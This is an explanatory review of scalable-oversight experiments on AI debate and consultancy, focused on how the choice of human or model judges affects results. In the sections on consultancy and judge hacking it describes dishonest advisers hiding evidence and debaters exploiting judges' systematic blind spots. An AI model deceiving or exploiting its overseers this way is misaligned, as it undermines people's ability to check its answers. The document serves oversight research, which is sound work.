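# How the choice of judges changed results in AI debate and consultancy experiments

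## Debate, consultancy and the people who judge them

Debate and consultancy are procedures for getting a correct answer from advisers who know more than the person asking and may be lying. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept that answer. AI safety researchers have tested both procedures, using people or language models as advisers or judges, and counted how often the judge reached the correct answer.

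Debate helped judges considerably in some experiments and not at all in others. The judges also differed between experiments, and some were AI models rather than people. These differences are an obvious possible explanation for the conflicting results, but it is hard to tell how much they explain because the questions, advisers and rules also changed.

### Why people may have to judge what they cannot check

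Companies train language models partly on human ratings. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, the training produces models that merely sound truthful.

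Scalable oversight is research on how a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system. The problem also arises outside training. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction, and then questions it about the reply, is in much the same position as a rater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this situation as structured like a consultancy, because one model defends one answer to a person who knows less.

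Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. If an adviser lies, an equally capable opponent has the knowledge and the motive to expose the lie, so honesty should win if lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge then only has to follow the argument, which is easier than working out the answer alone, though some people may be better at following it than others.

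Debate came first, and Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline to compare it with. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, because the consultant is instructed to mislead the judge in half of all sessions, while a real model might mislead its raters only occasionally.

### The same question under both protocols

In a short story invented for this example, a harbour pilot named Tobin refuses to bring a freighter into port. The question is why he refuses. The correct answer is that he has noticed the ship's papers are forged, and the wrong answer is that the storm frightens him. The advisers have read the story, but the judge sees only the question and the two answers.

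Under Michael and colleagues' debate rules, the judge first gives each answer a probability, usually close to 50%. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. One quotes a passage in which Tobin sees that the seal on the cargo list is a design the port stopped using in the spring. The other quotes a line in which his hands shake as the waves come over the breakwater. The software highlights both quotations to show the judge that they are genuine.

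The judge now revises the probabilities and writes back, perhaps asking what Tobin does after he sees the seal. The debater arguing for the forged papers replies that Tobin's hands shake later, after he has read the list, and quotes a remark that he has brought worse ships through worse water. The debater arguing for the storm points out that Tobin puts the list back in its folder without a word. The judge can ask for another round or stop. When the judge stops, the answer with the higher probability is the verdict.

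In the consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the consultant will defend, and the judge is not told the result. A consultant assigned the storm quotes the waves and the shaking hands. When the judge asks whether anything about the ship itself bothered Tobin, the consultant answers that it was old and lay low in the water, which made the storm more dangerous. The cargo list never comes up, because the consultant does not mention it and the judge does not know it exists. If the coin had landed the other way, an equally confident consultant would have told the judge about the seal, and the judge would have had to wonder whether it was a minor detail exaggerated into a motive.

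The rules vary in ways that bear on what a judge can contribute. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, and gave the consultant double so that the judge received the same amount of material per round. They ranked judges by a score:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stays at 50% and stops immediately scores −1. One who continues twice and reaches 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42. Continuing is worthwhile only if the judge expects the new information to add more to the score than the 0.05 deducted for each extra round.

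Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the length at three rounds, with 150 words per round for each debater and 300 for a consultant. They ran each protocol in two versions. In the interactive version, the human judge commented between rounds. In the static version, the human judge read a finished transcript and so could not use any skill at cross-examination. For static consultancies, a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, had already asked the questions.

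### Hiding the text from the judge

To test whether judges reach the truth, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judges do not. The usual solution is information asymmetry, in which the advisers can read a source text that the judge cannot. Even a judge as clever as the advisers then depends on them. Fiction works well as the source text because nobody can work out from general knowledge, for example, why an invented pilot turned a ship away.

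Most of the experiments that gave human judges limited or no access to a text draw on *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired writers read each text in full and then wrote questions about it, with four possible answers per question. In one test of the questions, five people had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then 5 seconds to answer after it disappeared from the screen. In a second test, three to five people read the text with no time limit. The hard subset contains the questions that most of the timed readers got wrong and the untimed readers got right. It has 3,360 of the 6,737 questions, about half.

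"Hard" therefore means hard to answer in 45 seconds. The questions are quite manageable for someone who has read the story. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample to new readers with no time limit, the majority vote of three readers was right on 89.1% of the hard questions.

Debate experiments keep two of each question's four answer options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story, since a single quotation would have settled those debates.

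Hiding the text from the judge is only a stand-in for the real worry, an AI system that understands more than its supervisor. Khan and colleagues distinguish this setup from capability asymmetry, where the advisers are stronger models than the judge and nobody hides anything. They still recommend hiding the text for models of that period, partly because a judge with all the facts can ignore the debate and work out the answer alone.

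Some experiments have tried other kinds of gap between advisers and judges. In two New York University pilots, described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, people who could not program decided which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and relied on the advisers being more capable than the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and gave the advisers reference sources to cite. Judges can bring knowledge and prejudice to questions like these, but not to a story they have never read.

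### Reference points, and the word "expert"

An accuracy of 75% means little by itself. The lower reference point is the unaided baseline, the accuracy of judges who see the question and the answers but hear no adviser. With two options, it would be 50% if judges could only guess, but it is higher when the wrong answer sounds less likely than the right one. Carro and colleagues measure the same thing by asking each judge for an answer before the session starts.

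The upper reference point comes from a text-access judge, who can read the source. Khan and colleagues measured this for language-model judges by giving them the full story. They did not run the same test with people, and instead took the 89% figure from Pang and colleagues. They said this figure was probably an underestimate because they had selected their questions more strictly.

Two earlier studies do not fit this scheme. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) let judges look at the text for 90 seconds. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Both tested whether arguments add anything to a limited look at the text with some relevant passages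 picked out, which is a tougher comparison than an unaided baseline. Neither study included consultancy, so they cannot show whether debate beats it.

"Expert" has more than one meaning in this literature. The "unreliable experts" in the title of Michael and colleagues' paper are advisers with access to the truth, which in the experiment meant people or models who could read the story. An "expert judge" in Khan and colleagues' paper is likewise a judge who can read the story. Neither use implies a profession, so a student who reads one science-fiction story is an expert only on questions about that story. Carro and colleagues, however, recruited "non-experts" in the ordinary sense, people without a background in the subject. A judge with professional knowledge, such as a programmer judging a debate about code, is better called a specialist judge. High accuracy among judges who can read the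 text is not evidence of how well a doctor would judge a medical debate.

### Scoring a consultancy

For debate, judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Consultancy needs more care, because so much depends on whether the consultant happened to be honest. Khan and colleagues work out the two cases separately and average them:

judge accuracy = ½ × (accuracy with honest consultants + accuracy with dishonest consultants)

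A judge who always believes the consultant scores 100% when the consultant is honest and 0% when the consultant is dishonest. The average is 50%, no better than chance. A judge who never believes the consultant also averages 50%.

Averaging this way matters when a judge sees unequal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants. If the trusting judge sees 12 honest consultants and 8 dishonest ones, a plain count gives 60% accuracy, while the formula still gives 50%. Khan and colleagues could have forced an even split for each judge, but they feared that judges would exploit it. A judge who had agreed with the first several consultants would have reason to start disagreeing with the rest.

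Two groups of judges can have the same accuracy even if one errs mostly by believing dishonest consultants and the other by doubting honest ones. If *h* is the share of honest consultants whom a judge believes and *d* is the share of dishonest ones, accuracy is ½(*h* + 1 − *d*), or ½ + ½(*h* − *d*), so it depends only on the difference between *h* and *d*. A trusting judge who believes 95% of the honest consultants and 55% of the dishonest ones scores 70%, and so does a suspicious judge who believes 60% and 20%.

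The even split between honest and dishonest consultants is open to objection, since most deployed models are right more than half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested this alongside ordinary consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a similar setup, in which participants knew that the model was usually right. In its first experiment the model was 75% accurate, so a participant who always deferred to it would have scored about 75%. Under ordinary consultancy, always deferring would score about 50%, because the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A protocol that beats ordinary consultancy may therefore still do worse than accepting a good model's answer.

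### Better judges, or a different winner

The debate-consultancy gap is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy under consultancy, in percentage points. Changing the judges could leave this gap alone and move both accuracies together. In the following invented figures, careful readers beat casual readers by 10 points under either protocol:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
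| Casual readers | 75% | 65% | +10 |
| Careful readers | 85% | 75% | +10 |

Careful readers are the better judges here, but anyone choosing between the protocols would choose debate with either group. A second set of invented figures replaces the careful readers with trained questioners, who are good at wearing down a lone consultant and get less from watching two advisers argue:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
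|---|---|---|---|
| Casual readers | 75% | 65% | +10 |
| Trained questioners | 75% | 80% | −5 |

The choice of protocol depends on who is judging. A judge-by-protocol interaction is a difference between groups of judges in the size or sign of the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy. A gap of 10 points in one group and 3 in another counts, even though the sign is the same. The gap will usually be somewhat smaller when judges are very good, since a group that already reaches 95% accuracy under consultancy can gain at most 5 points from debate.

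People tend to confuse these two possibilities when they say that a result "depends on the judges". Estimating how many wrong answers will get through requires the level of accuracy, while deciding whether to build a debate system requires the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy. Measuring that gap takes the same kind of judges under both protocols, so it can't be done by comparing one study's debate accuracy with another's.

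### Who the judges have been

Judge populations differ widely in how researchers screened, trained and paid them, as well as in occupation. Judges in the single-turn study passed a short reading test, then earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for each correct answer. Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour and gave their judges a week of training and a week of trial questions before the main experiment. The screening criteria also differed. The two-turn study kept the judges who had been most accurate in a pilot, while Khan and colleagues avoided selecting on correct answers and kept those who tended to agree with the others and explained their decisions well.

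In some experiments, including those by Kenton and colleagues, the judges are all language models, so screening judges means choosing which model to use. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, likewise had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones, on problems in code, logic and mathematics.

| Study | Year | Who judged | Screening | Who argued | What debate was compared with |
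|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 2022 | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | Approval rating of at least 98%; reading test | 14 freelance writers | Text alone; text with snippets |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 2022 | 16 Upwork freelancers | Written application; top half of 32 in a pilot | Freelance writers | Text with snippets |
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | 19 people at New York University: 12 debate-team undergraduates, 6 members of the research team, 1 master's student | Mostly recruited for experience in debate or argument | The same people; GPT-4 in separate sessions | Consultancy |
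| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | 21 annotators from the Pareto platform; language models | Referral and vetting; 30 cut to 21 on agreement and quality of explanations | Language models, chiefly GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy; unaided baseline |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | Language models | Choice of weaker models | Stronger language models | Consultancy; open consultancy; direct answering |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | 2024 | 5 non-programmers | Had already judged for Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, then Claude 3 Opus | Consultancy |
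| Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | 68 Prolific participants, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19; language models | Belief surveys and further screening of 650 candidates | GPT-4o | Consultancy |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 2025 | 192 Prolific participants | Approval rating of at least 97% | GPT-4, giving arguments for both answers before a free conversation | The free conversation alone |
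| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | 507 Prolific participants across five conditions; language models | English as first language; approval rating of 95%; balanced by prior belief | Claude Opus 4.5 | Consultancy; judges' own earlier answers |
| Elasky and colleagues | 2026 | Language models | Choice of weaker models | Stronger language models | Consultancy |

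## Three explanations of why results differ between studies

Researchers explain the conflicting results in three ways. Some hold that debate beats consultancy whoever the judges are, so any conflict must come from something else. Others think the results depend largely on the choice of judges. A third group attributes the results mostly to the advisers and the set-up. Few people accept only one of these explanations, and several papers provide evidence for more than one.

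### Debate wins whoever judges

Khan and colleagues used several language models, and then people, as judges, and debate outperformed consultancy with all of them. They concluded that debate is "robust to variation in judge skill".

According to this explanation, a judge facing a dishonest consultant must guess what the consultant is leaving out and ask for it, whereas in a debate the opponent brings it up without being asked. Khan and colleagues read through the consultancies that their human judges got wrong, and in 74% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

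Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a poor questioner gets the hidden evidence out of a dishonest consultant 20% of the time, and a good questioner 60% of the time. Now add an opponent who produces the evidence 90% of the time, whatever the judge asks. The evidence stays hidden only if the opponent and the judge both miss it, so for the poor questioner it comes out in

1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 92%

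of debates. For the good questioner the figure is 96%. A 40-point difference between the judges has shrunk to 4 points. Khan and colleagues' human judges fit this pattern. Their individual accuracies varied less under debate than under consultancy, mainly because they differed so much in how well they coped with dishonest consultants.

"Robust" here can only mean that debate beat consultancy with every judge. In the same paper, stronger judge models were more accurate in debates, and debate's lead over consultancy grew as the judge model improved, which is a judge-by-protocol interaction.

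If a group of judges did no better with two competent advisers than with one, that would count against this view, provided the advisers had evidence to show. Khan and colleagues insist on this condition because, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. An opponent also can't expose every flawed argument. In an obfuscated argument, one of many steps is false and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can then only guess where the error lies, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, and so has nothing definite to show the judge.

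### The judges make the result

Carro and colleagues open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim: "The case is won or lost in jury selection." In their experiments, debate made human judges more accurate but did little to improve the accuracy of most of the weaker language models they tried as judges.

Irving and Amanda Askell had given a reason to expect such differences in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They suggested that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust will hear about the bias from one of the debaters and correct for it. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look will learn where from the honest debater. But a judge who accepts anything that confirms an existing opinion will hear plenty of confirmation, and misleading that judge may be the best way to win.

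Irving and Askell expected debate to work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it, though they called this only an intuition. If they are right, selecting and training judges is part of making debate work, because screening would find people above the threshold and training might raise others above it. Two studies could also get opposite results from the same protocol because one used judges above the threshold and the other used judges below it.

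One of the New York University study's co-authors made a more modest claim in an online discussion of the paper, writing that more careful judges could probably raise debate accuracy to at least 90%. This co-author and Julian Michael had judged 36 of the debates between people and got every one right. Judges with the study's average accuracy of 84% would do this only about once in 500 attempts, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. However, these two were the best judges in the group, identified after the results were known, and 36 debates is a small sample.

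In the same comment, the co-author also thought that more careful judges would have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, but not those in consultancies, where a dishonest consultant had often outmanoeuvred the judge. If so, better judges would widen debate's lead over consultancy, and someone who believes that judges matter a great deal can still expect debate to win.

A judge's bias differs from carelessness because a debater can learn to exploit it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compared this to finding a bug in the human judge, and it is now called judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

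The argument depends on the errors being systematic. If a judge picks the wrong winner at random in one debate out of ten, the honest debater still wins the other nine, so training still rewards honesty. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), random errors should average out over training. But if a judge always takes trembling hands as a sign of fear, a debater can exploit that error. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic errors.

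Recursive debate makes the problem worse. The advisers break a claim into smaller claims and pursue the disputed ones until they reach something a person can judge directly. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the process as a tree whose leaves are the questions people answer. A verdict can depend on a single small claim, and the dishonest debater has some influence over which one.

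Suppose a judge is reliably wrong about 2% of small claims, and a dishonest debater can argue the case in 50 ways, each ending at a different claim. If the blind spots are scattered at random and the opponent can't steer the debate elsewhere, the chance that at least one of the 50 routes ends at a blind spot is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A judge who is right about 98% of claims could still be misled in most debates by an adviser who knows which 2% the judge gets wrong. This is why Voudouris, Witte and Akata care more about the worst claim an adversary can reach than about average accuracy.

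One proposed partial remedy is to use a jury whose members have different weaknesses. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, however many judges are added. As another remedy, the safety case sketch suggests letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to get wrong.

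There is some evidence that judge hacking happens with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with an AI judge instead of a human rater, predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in the paper's experiments, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Khan and colleagues had set the same 150-word limit for each debater's turn. They also had each debater write 16 drafts and used a language model to pick the most persuasive, which made their judges more accurate.

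Picking the best of 16 drafts exploits a judge's weaknesses far less than training does, and none of the comparisons of debate and consultancy with human judges trained a model against those judges. Judge hacking could therefore be a serious danger in future training and still explain little of the difference between the published results. The view that judges were decisive in those results would be hard to defend if researchers gave the same transcripts to very different groups of judges and the gap between debate and consultancy hardly changed.

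### The set-up and the advisers make the result

In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when humans argued, but there was no detectable difference when GPT-4 argued. All the judges came from the same group of 19 people, so although the mix shifted somewhat between conditions, a change of judges is not the obvious explanation for the different results.

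Another explanation is that the advisers differed in skill. Better debaters should raise judges' accuracy because the honest debater finds the passage that settles the question, while better consultants should lower it because the dishonest ones hide that passage more cleverly. GPT-4 was poor at both jobs. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human advisers did, and it often repeated quotations.

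In the example with two invented questioners, the hidden evidence came out in 92% of the poor questioner's debates and 96% of the good one's when the opponent was strong. If the opponent produces the evidence only 30% of the time, those figures fall to 44% and 72%. Both questioners then gain much less from debate, although their questioning skill hasn't changed.

Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge throughout. More persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy, and more persuasive consultants lowered it. The researchers suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves their arguments for wrong ones, and a consultancy has no opponent to rebut those arguments.

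The set-up also matters, above all whether the advisers know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can beat consultancy in the hidden-story experiments because it brings the judge evidence from the text, and that the gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Carro and colleagues, who also discuss jury selection, use this explanation for the difference between their results and those of Khan and colleagues, whose AI judges couldn't have known the answers in advance and gained from debate. Carro and colleagues' AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they started with high accuracy and had little left to learn.

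If this view were entirely right, changing the judges while keeping the transcripts fixed would not change the gap between debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues did this with language models as judges, and the gap changed because stronger models did clearly better on the debates but only slightly better on the consultancies. The choice of judge therefore has some effect, at least when the judges are AI models. It is still unclear how large that effect is compared with the effect of advisers and set-up, and whether human judges differ in the same way.

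### Where the predictions differ

The three views predict different things about five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If debate wins whoever judges | If the judges make the result | If the set-up and the advisers make the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The null results of 2022 | They don't test the claim, because neither study included consultancy | Better judges would have gained from the arguments | The arguments had little to add to what judges could read for themselves |
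| Differences between individual judges | Small under debate, with debate ahead for nearly everyone | Large, with debate behind for some | Small once everyone has the same questions and advisers |
| Prior beliefs | The opponent corrects them | Debate can strengthen them | Debate helps less, because the judge has to give up a belief as well as learn a fact |
| Missing subject skill | The opponent explains what the judge can't work out | Debate fails below some level of skill | Debate helps if the advisers can show evidence that a layperson can check |
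| AI judges | Debate leads with every model | The gap varies from model to model | The gap depends on what the advisers know and the judge model doesn't |

Michael and colleagues attribute the 2022 results to the set-up. The debaters in those studies faced at most one refutation, so they never had to keep defending a claim, and the judges couldn't question them. Judges who had 90 seconds with the text may also have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. The choice of judges doesn't easily explain why the two-turn study found no effect, because that study kept only the most accurate half of its pilot group.

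Differences between individual judges are useful evidence because judges in one study share the same rules and advisers, but it is easy to read too much into them when each judge sees few debates. If a judge's true accuracy is 80%, their score over 20 debates has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so two equally good judges can easily score 10 points apart.

The experiments with hidden stories provide little evidence about the effect of prior beliefs, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test debate on judges with strong views. Subject skill is a separate matter. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and the limits of a supervisor's expertise as two different bottlenecks. A judge with no opinion about a medical malpractice case may still be unable to tell whether the treatment was reasonable.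 Hiding a story from the judge doesn't reproduce that difficulty, because anyone can understand the relevant passage once they read it.

AI judges are the easiest to swap because a researcher can run thousands of judgements on identical transcripts, but the results are hard to apply to people. Khan and colleagues had human judges assess two weaker advisers, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which AI judges had given very different ratings for persuasiveness. The human judges' results were very similar for both advisers. Khan and colleagues took this to suggest that humans and language models find different things persuasive.

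## The 2022 studies in which arguments did not help freelance judges

In 2022 a group at New York University ran two experiments in which freelancers answered hard questions from the *QuALITY* dataset, sometimes with arguments for both answers and sometimes without. The arguments did not make the freelancers more accurate in either experiment. Debate did better in later work on the same dataset with other judges, but most of the evidence points to the set-up, rather than the freelancers, as the reason the arguments did not help in 2022. However, neither study tested judges picked for their skill at weighing arguments.

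### One argument for each answer

Sam Bowman's group ran both experiments. As Bowman (2022) explained in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, the group wanted to get reliable answers about a 5,000-word story from people who hadn't spent the 20 minutes or so it takes to read it.

In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues gave writers the whole story and had each writer argue for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. The two writers on a question worked independently, so neither could reply to the other. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge who chose their answer if it was correct, and 50 cents if it was wrong.

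One question was what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The correct answer was that he didn't expect anyone in a smart bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a genuine line in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and argued with some plausibility that he cared little for symbols of prestige.

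The judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of 400 workers who took a reading test, 249 reached the required accuracy of 90%, and 194 of those went on to judge. They could take as long as they liked to read the question and the two answers. Then a 90-second timer started and the story appeared on screen, alone, with both writers' quotations, or with the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to that place in the story. When the time ran out, everything but the question and answers disappeared, and the judge had 30 seconds to choose an answer.

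Each judge rotated through the three conditions but never saw the same question twice. About one task in ten was an attention check with an easy answer. Judges had to score at least 60% on these checks to continue, and only 6.2% failed to do so.

Parrish and colleagues reported exact accuracies for three groups of questions, which differed in how the team had picked the wrong answer. Some wrong answers had fooled earlier readers who were in a hurry, some were the alternatives that unhurried readers had found most tempting, and some were both.

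| Whom the wrong answer had tempted | Story alone | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Questions in the top row made up about half the set, so overall accuracy was roughly 67% with the story alone, 73% with quotations added, and 71% with both quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues treated the drop of 2 or 3 points from adding arguments as no clear effect rather than as harm.

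A survey of 91 judges gives some idea of why the arguments did not help. Judges who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no difference. Fifty-one said they used the arguments, and another 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after being misled too often. Judges also slightly preferred longer arguments, choosing an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every 10 extra words in its argument. Since right and wrong answers had arguments of similar length, this preference added error without systematically favouring either side.

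### Counter-arguments, more time and the option to abstain

In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues reused the earlier arguments and hired professional writers through the freelancing site Upwork to write counter-arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The correct answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. One counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The other was that the masters were probably bounty hunters, going by context.

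The judges were new, and the researchers chose them with more care. They received 144 applications, each with two short pieces of writing, one of them a persuasive story about the applicant's favourite fruit. They rated 56 applicants as strong candidates and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot, they kept the 16 who had been most accurate once given access to the story.

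Judges now had up to five minutes for each of two judgements. They had the opening arguments for the first and the counter-arguments as well for the second. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and the quotations but no arguments.

Judges could also abstain. They answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant no answer, and their bonus depended on how far they moved it and whether they were right. At first, a judge who was 65% sure could expect about 18 cents from a cautious answer and 15 cents from abstaining. The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and several said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers then strengthened the incentive to abstain, so that the same judge could expect about 17 cents from a cautious answer and 20 cents from abstaining. They also told the judges that nobody would lose the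 job for abstaining often.

The last column below leaves out abstentions and gives the share of the remaining answers that were correct.

| Incentive to abstain | Judgement | What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | First | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Weaker | First | Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
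| Weaker | Second | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Weaker | Second | Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Stronger | First | Quotations | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Stronger | First | Quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Stronger | Second | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Stronger | Second | Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

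Excluding abstentions, judges' second judgements under the weaker incentive were 81% accurate (74.8 ÷ (74.8 + 17.5)) when they saw no arguments and 78% accurate (72.2 ÷ (72.2 + 20.7)) when they saw arguments and counter-arguments. Under the stronger incentive, both figures were 83%. The counter-arguments made almost no difference.

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. However, the degrees of freedom in the paper's analysis of confidence imply that it covered only 13 judges, and a sample that small could easily miss a real effect of a few points in either direction.

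Judges did answer fewer questions under the stronger incentive. In second judgements, the share of correct answers fell by about 8 percentage points with or without arguments, while the share of wrong answers fell by 7 points with arguments and 4 without. If the questions were equally hard in both phases, about half of the answers that judges withheld after reading arguments would have been wrong, compared with a third when they had read none. The arguments seem to have led judges to some additional wrong answers that they weren't sure of and withheld when the incentive favoured caution more strongly. However, the stronger incentive came later in the study, so practice may account for part of the change.

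Differences in payment rules matter when comparing studies. Judges from the same small pool went from 78% to 83% when the payment rules changed. If the two figures had come from different papers, the increase could have looked like a difference in skill.

### Would better judges have gained from the arguments?

Bowman came closest to blaming the judges, writing in reply to a question about the single-turn result that such a debate would need "an extremely careful judge, which we don't quite have, given the time constraint". This explanation is as much about the time limit as about the judges, since even a careful judge can check only a limited amount of a story in 90 seconds.

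The time limit probably did not hold these judges back, however. The median judge who saw arguments submitted an answer after 57 seconds, and judges who took longer were no more accurate. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference. The pilot judges had also passed a harder test than the main group. They answered 15 questions on a 3,500-word passage and then completed a trial of the judging task.

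"Unskilled crowdworkers" is therefore a poor description of the judges in either study. The two-turn study comes close to testing how better judges would have done, because it replaced the Mechanical Turk workers with a more select group and gave them over three times as long. Accuracy with the story and quotations was about 73% in the single-turn study and 81% in the two-turn study, leaving out abstentions. Adding arguments lowered the first figure by 2 or 3 points and the second by about 3. The new judges were more accurate, but the arguments had almost the same effect on them. The option to abstain could account for some of the rise in accuracy, so the rise doesn't show exactly how much better the new judges were.

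Individual judges differed in skill. In the single-turn study, judges who did well with the story alone also tended to do well with arguments (the correlation was 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match). Parrish and colleagues suggest that some people were better at working out which words to search for. That skill helps in this task but has little to do with deciding which of two advisers is lying.

Both studies also selected judges for similar reading skills. The Mechanical Turk workers had to pass a reading test, and the Upwork judges had to do well when they could see the story to stay in the study. People who can find the answer in the text unaided need arguments less, so this screening raises accuracy in every condition and may shrink the benefit of debate. Neither study selected judges for their ability to compare arguments or trained them to do it, so the results don't rule out that judges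 with that ability would have benefited from the arguments.

### What new judges would not have changed

Michael and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2022 papers, attributed the results to the short exchanges, the judges' inability to ask questions and the judges' access to the story. They did not cite the judges' skill, and different judges would have faced the same three conditions.

In 2022 the main problem seemed to be that the debates were too short. Parrish and colleagues wondered whether arguments help only when each side can point out the other's flaws. In a comment on Bowman's post, Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments on long texts, also suspected that the problem was a lack of depth. Paul Christiano strongly suspected that debates of several turns could handle these questions. The two-turn study added one round of replies and found no benefit. Its reviewers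 judged that about 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they attacked. Michael and colleagues could still object that one reply is too few.

Later experiments suggest that debate length does not explain the whole result. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes debates on *QuALITY* in which each side made a single statement without seeing the other's. The judge was a language model that could not see the story. Before any training for the task, it was right 73.1% of the time with the statements and 67.2% without them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that model judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Khan and colleagues, who also hid the story from their model judges, tried up to six rounds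 and found that the judges were most accurate after one or two.

These judges were all AIs, and people may get more from a long exchange. But the chance to ask questions did not help Khan and colleagues' human judges, who were exactly as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could intervene between rounds. Being unable to ask questions is therefore unlikely to explain why arguments did not help the freelancers.

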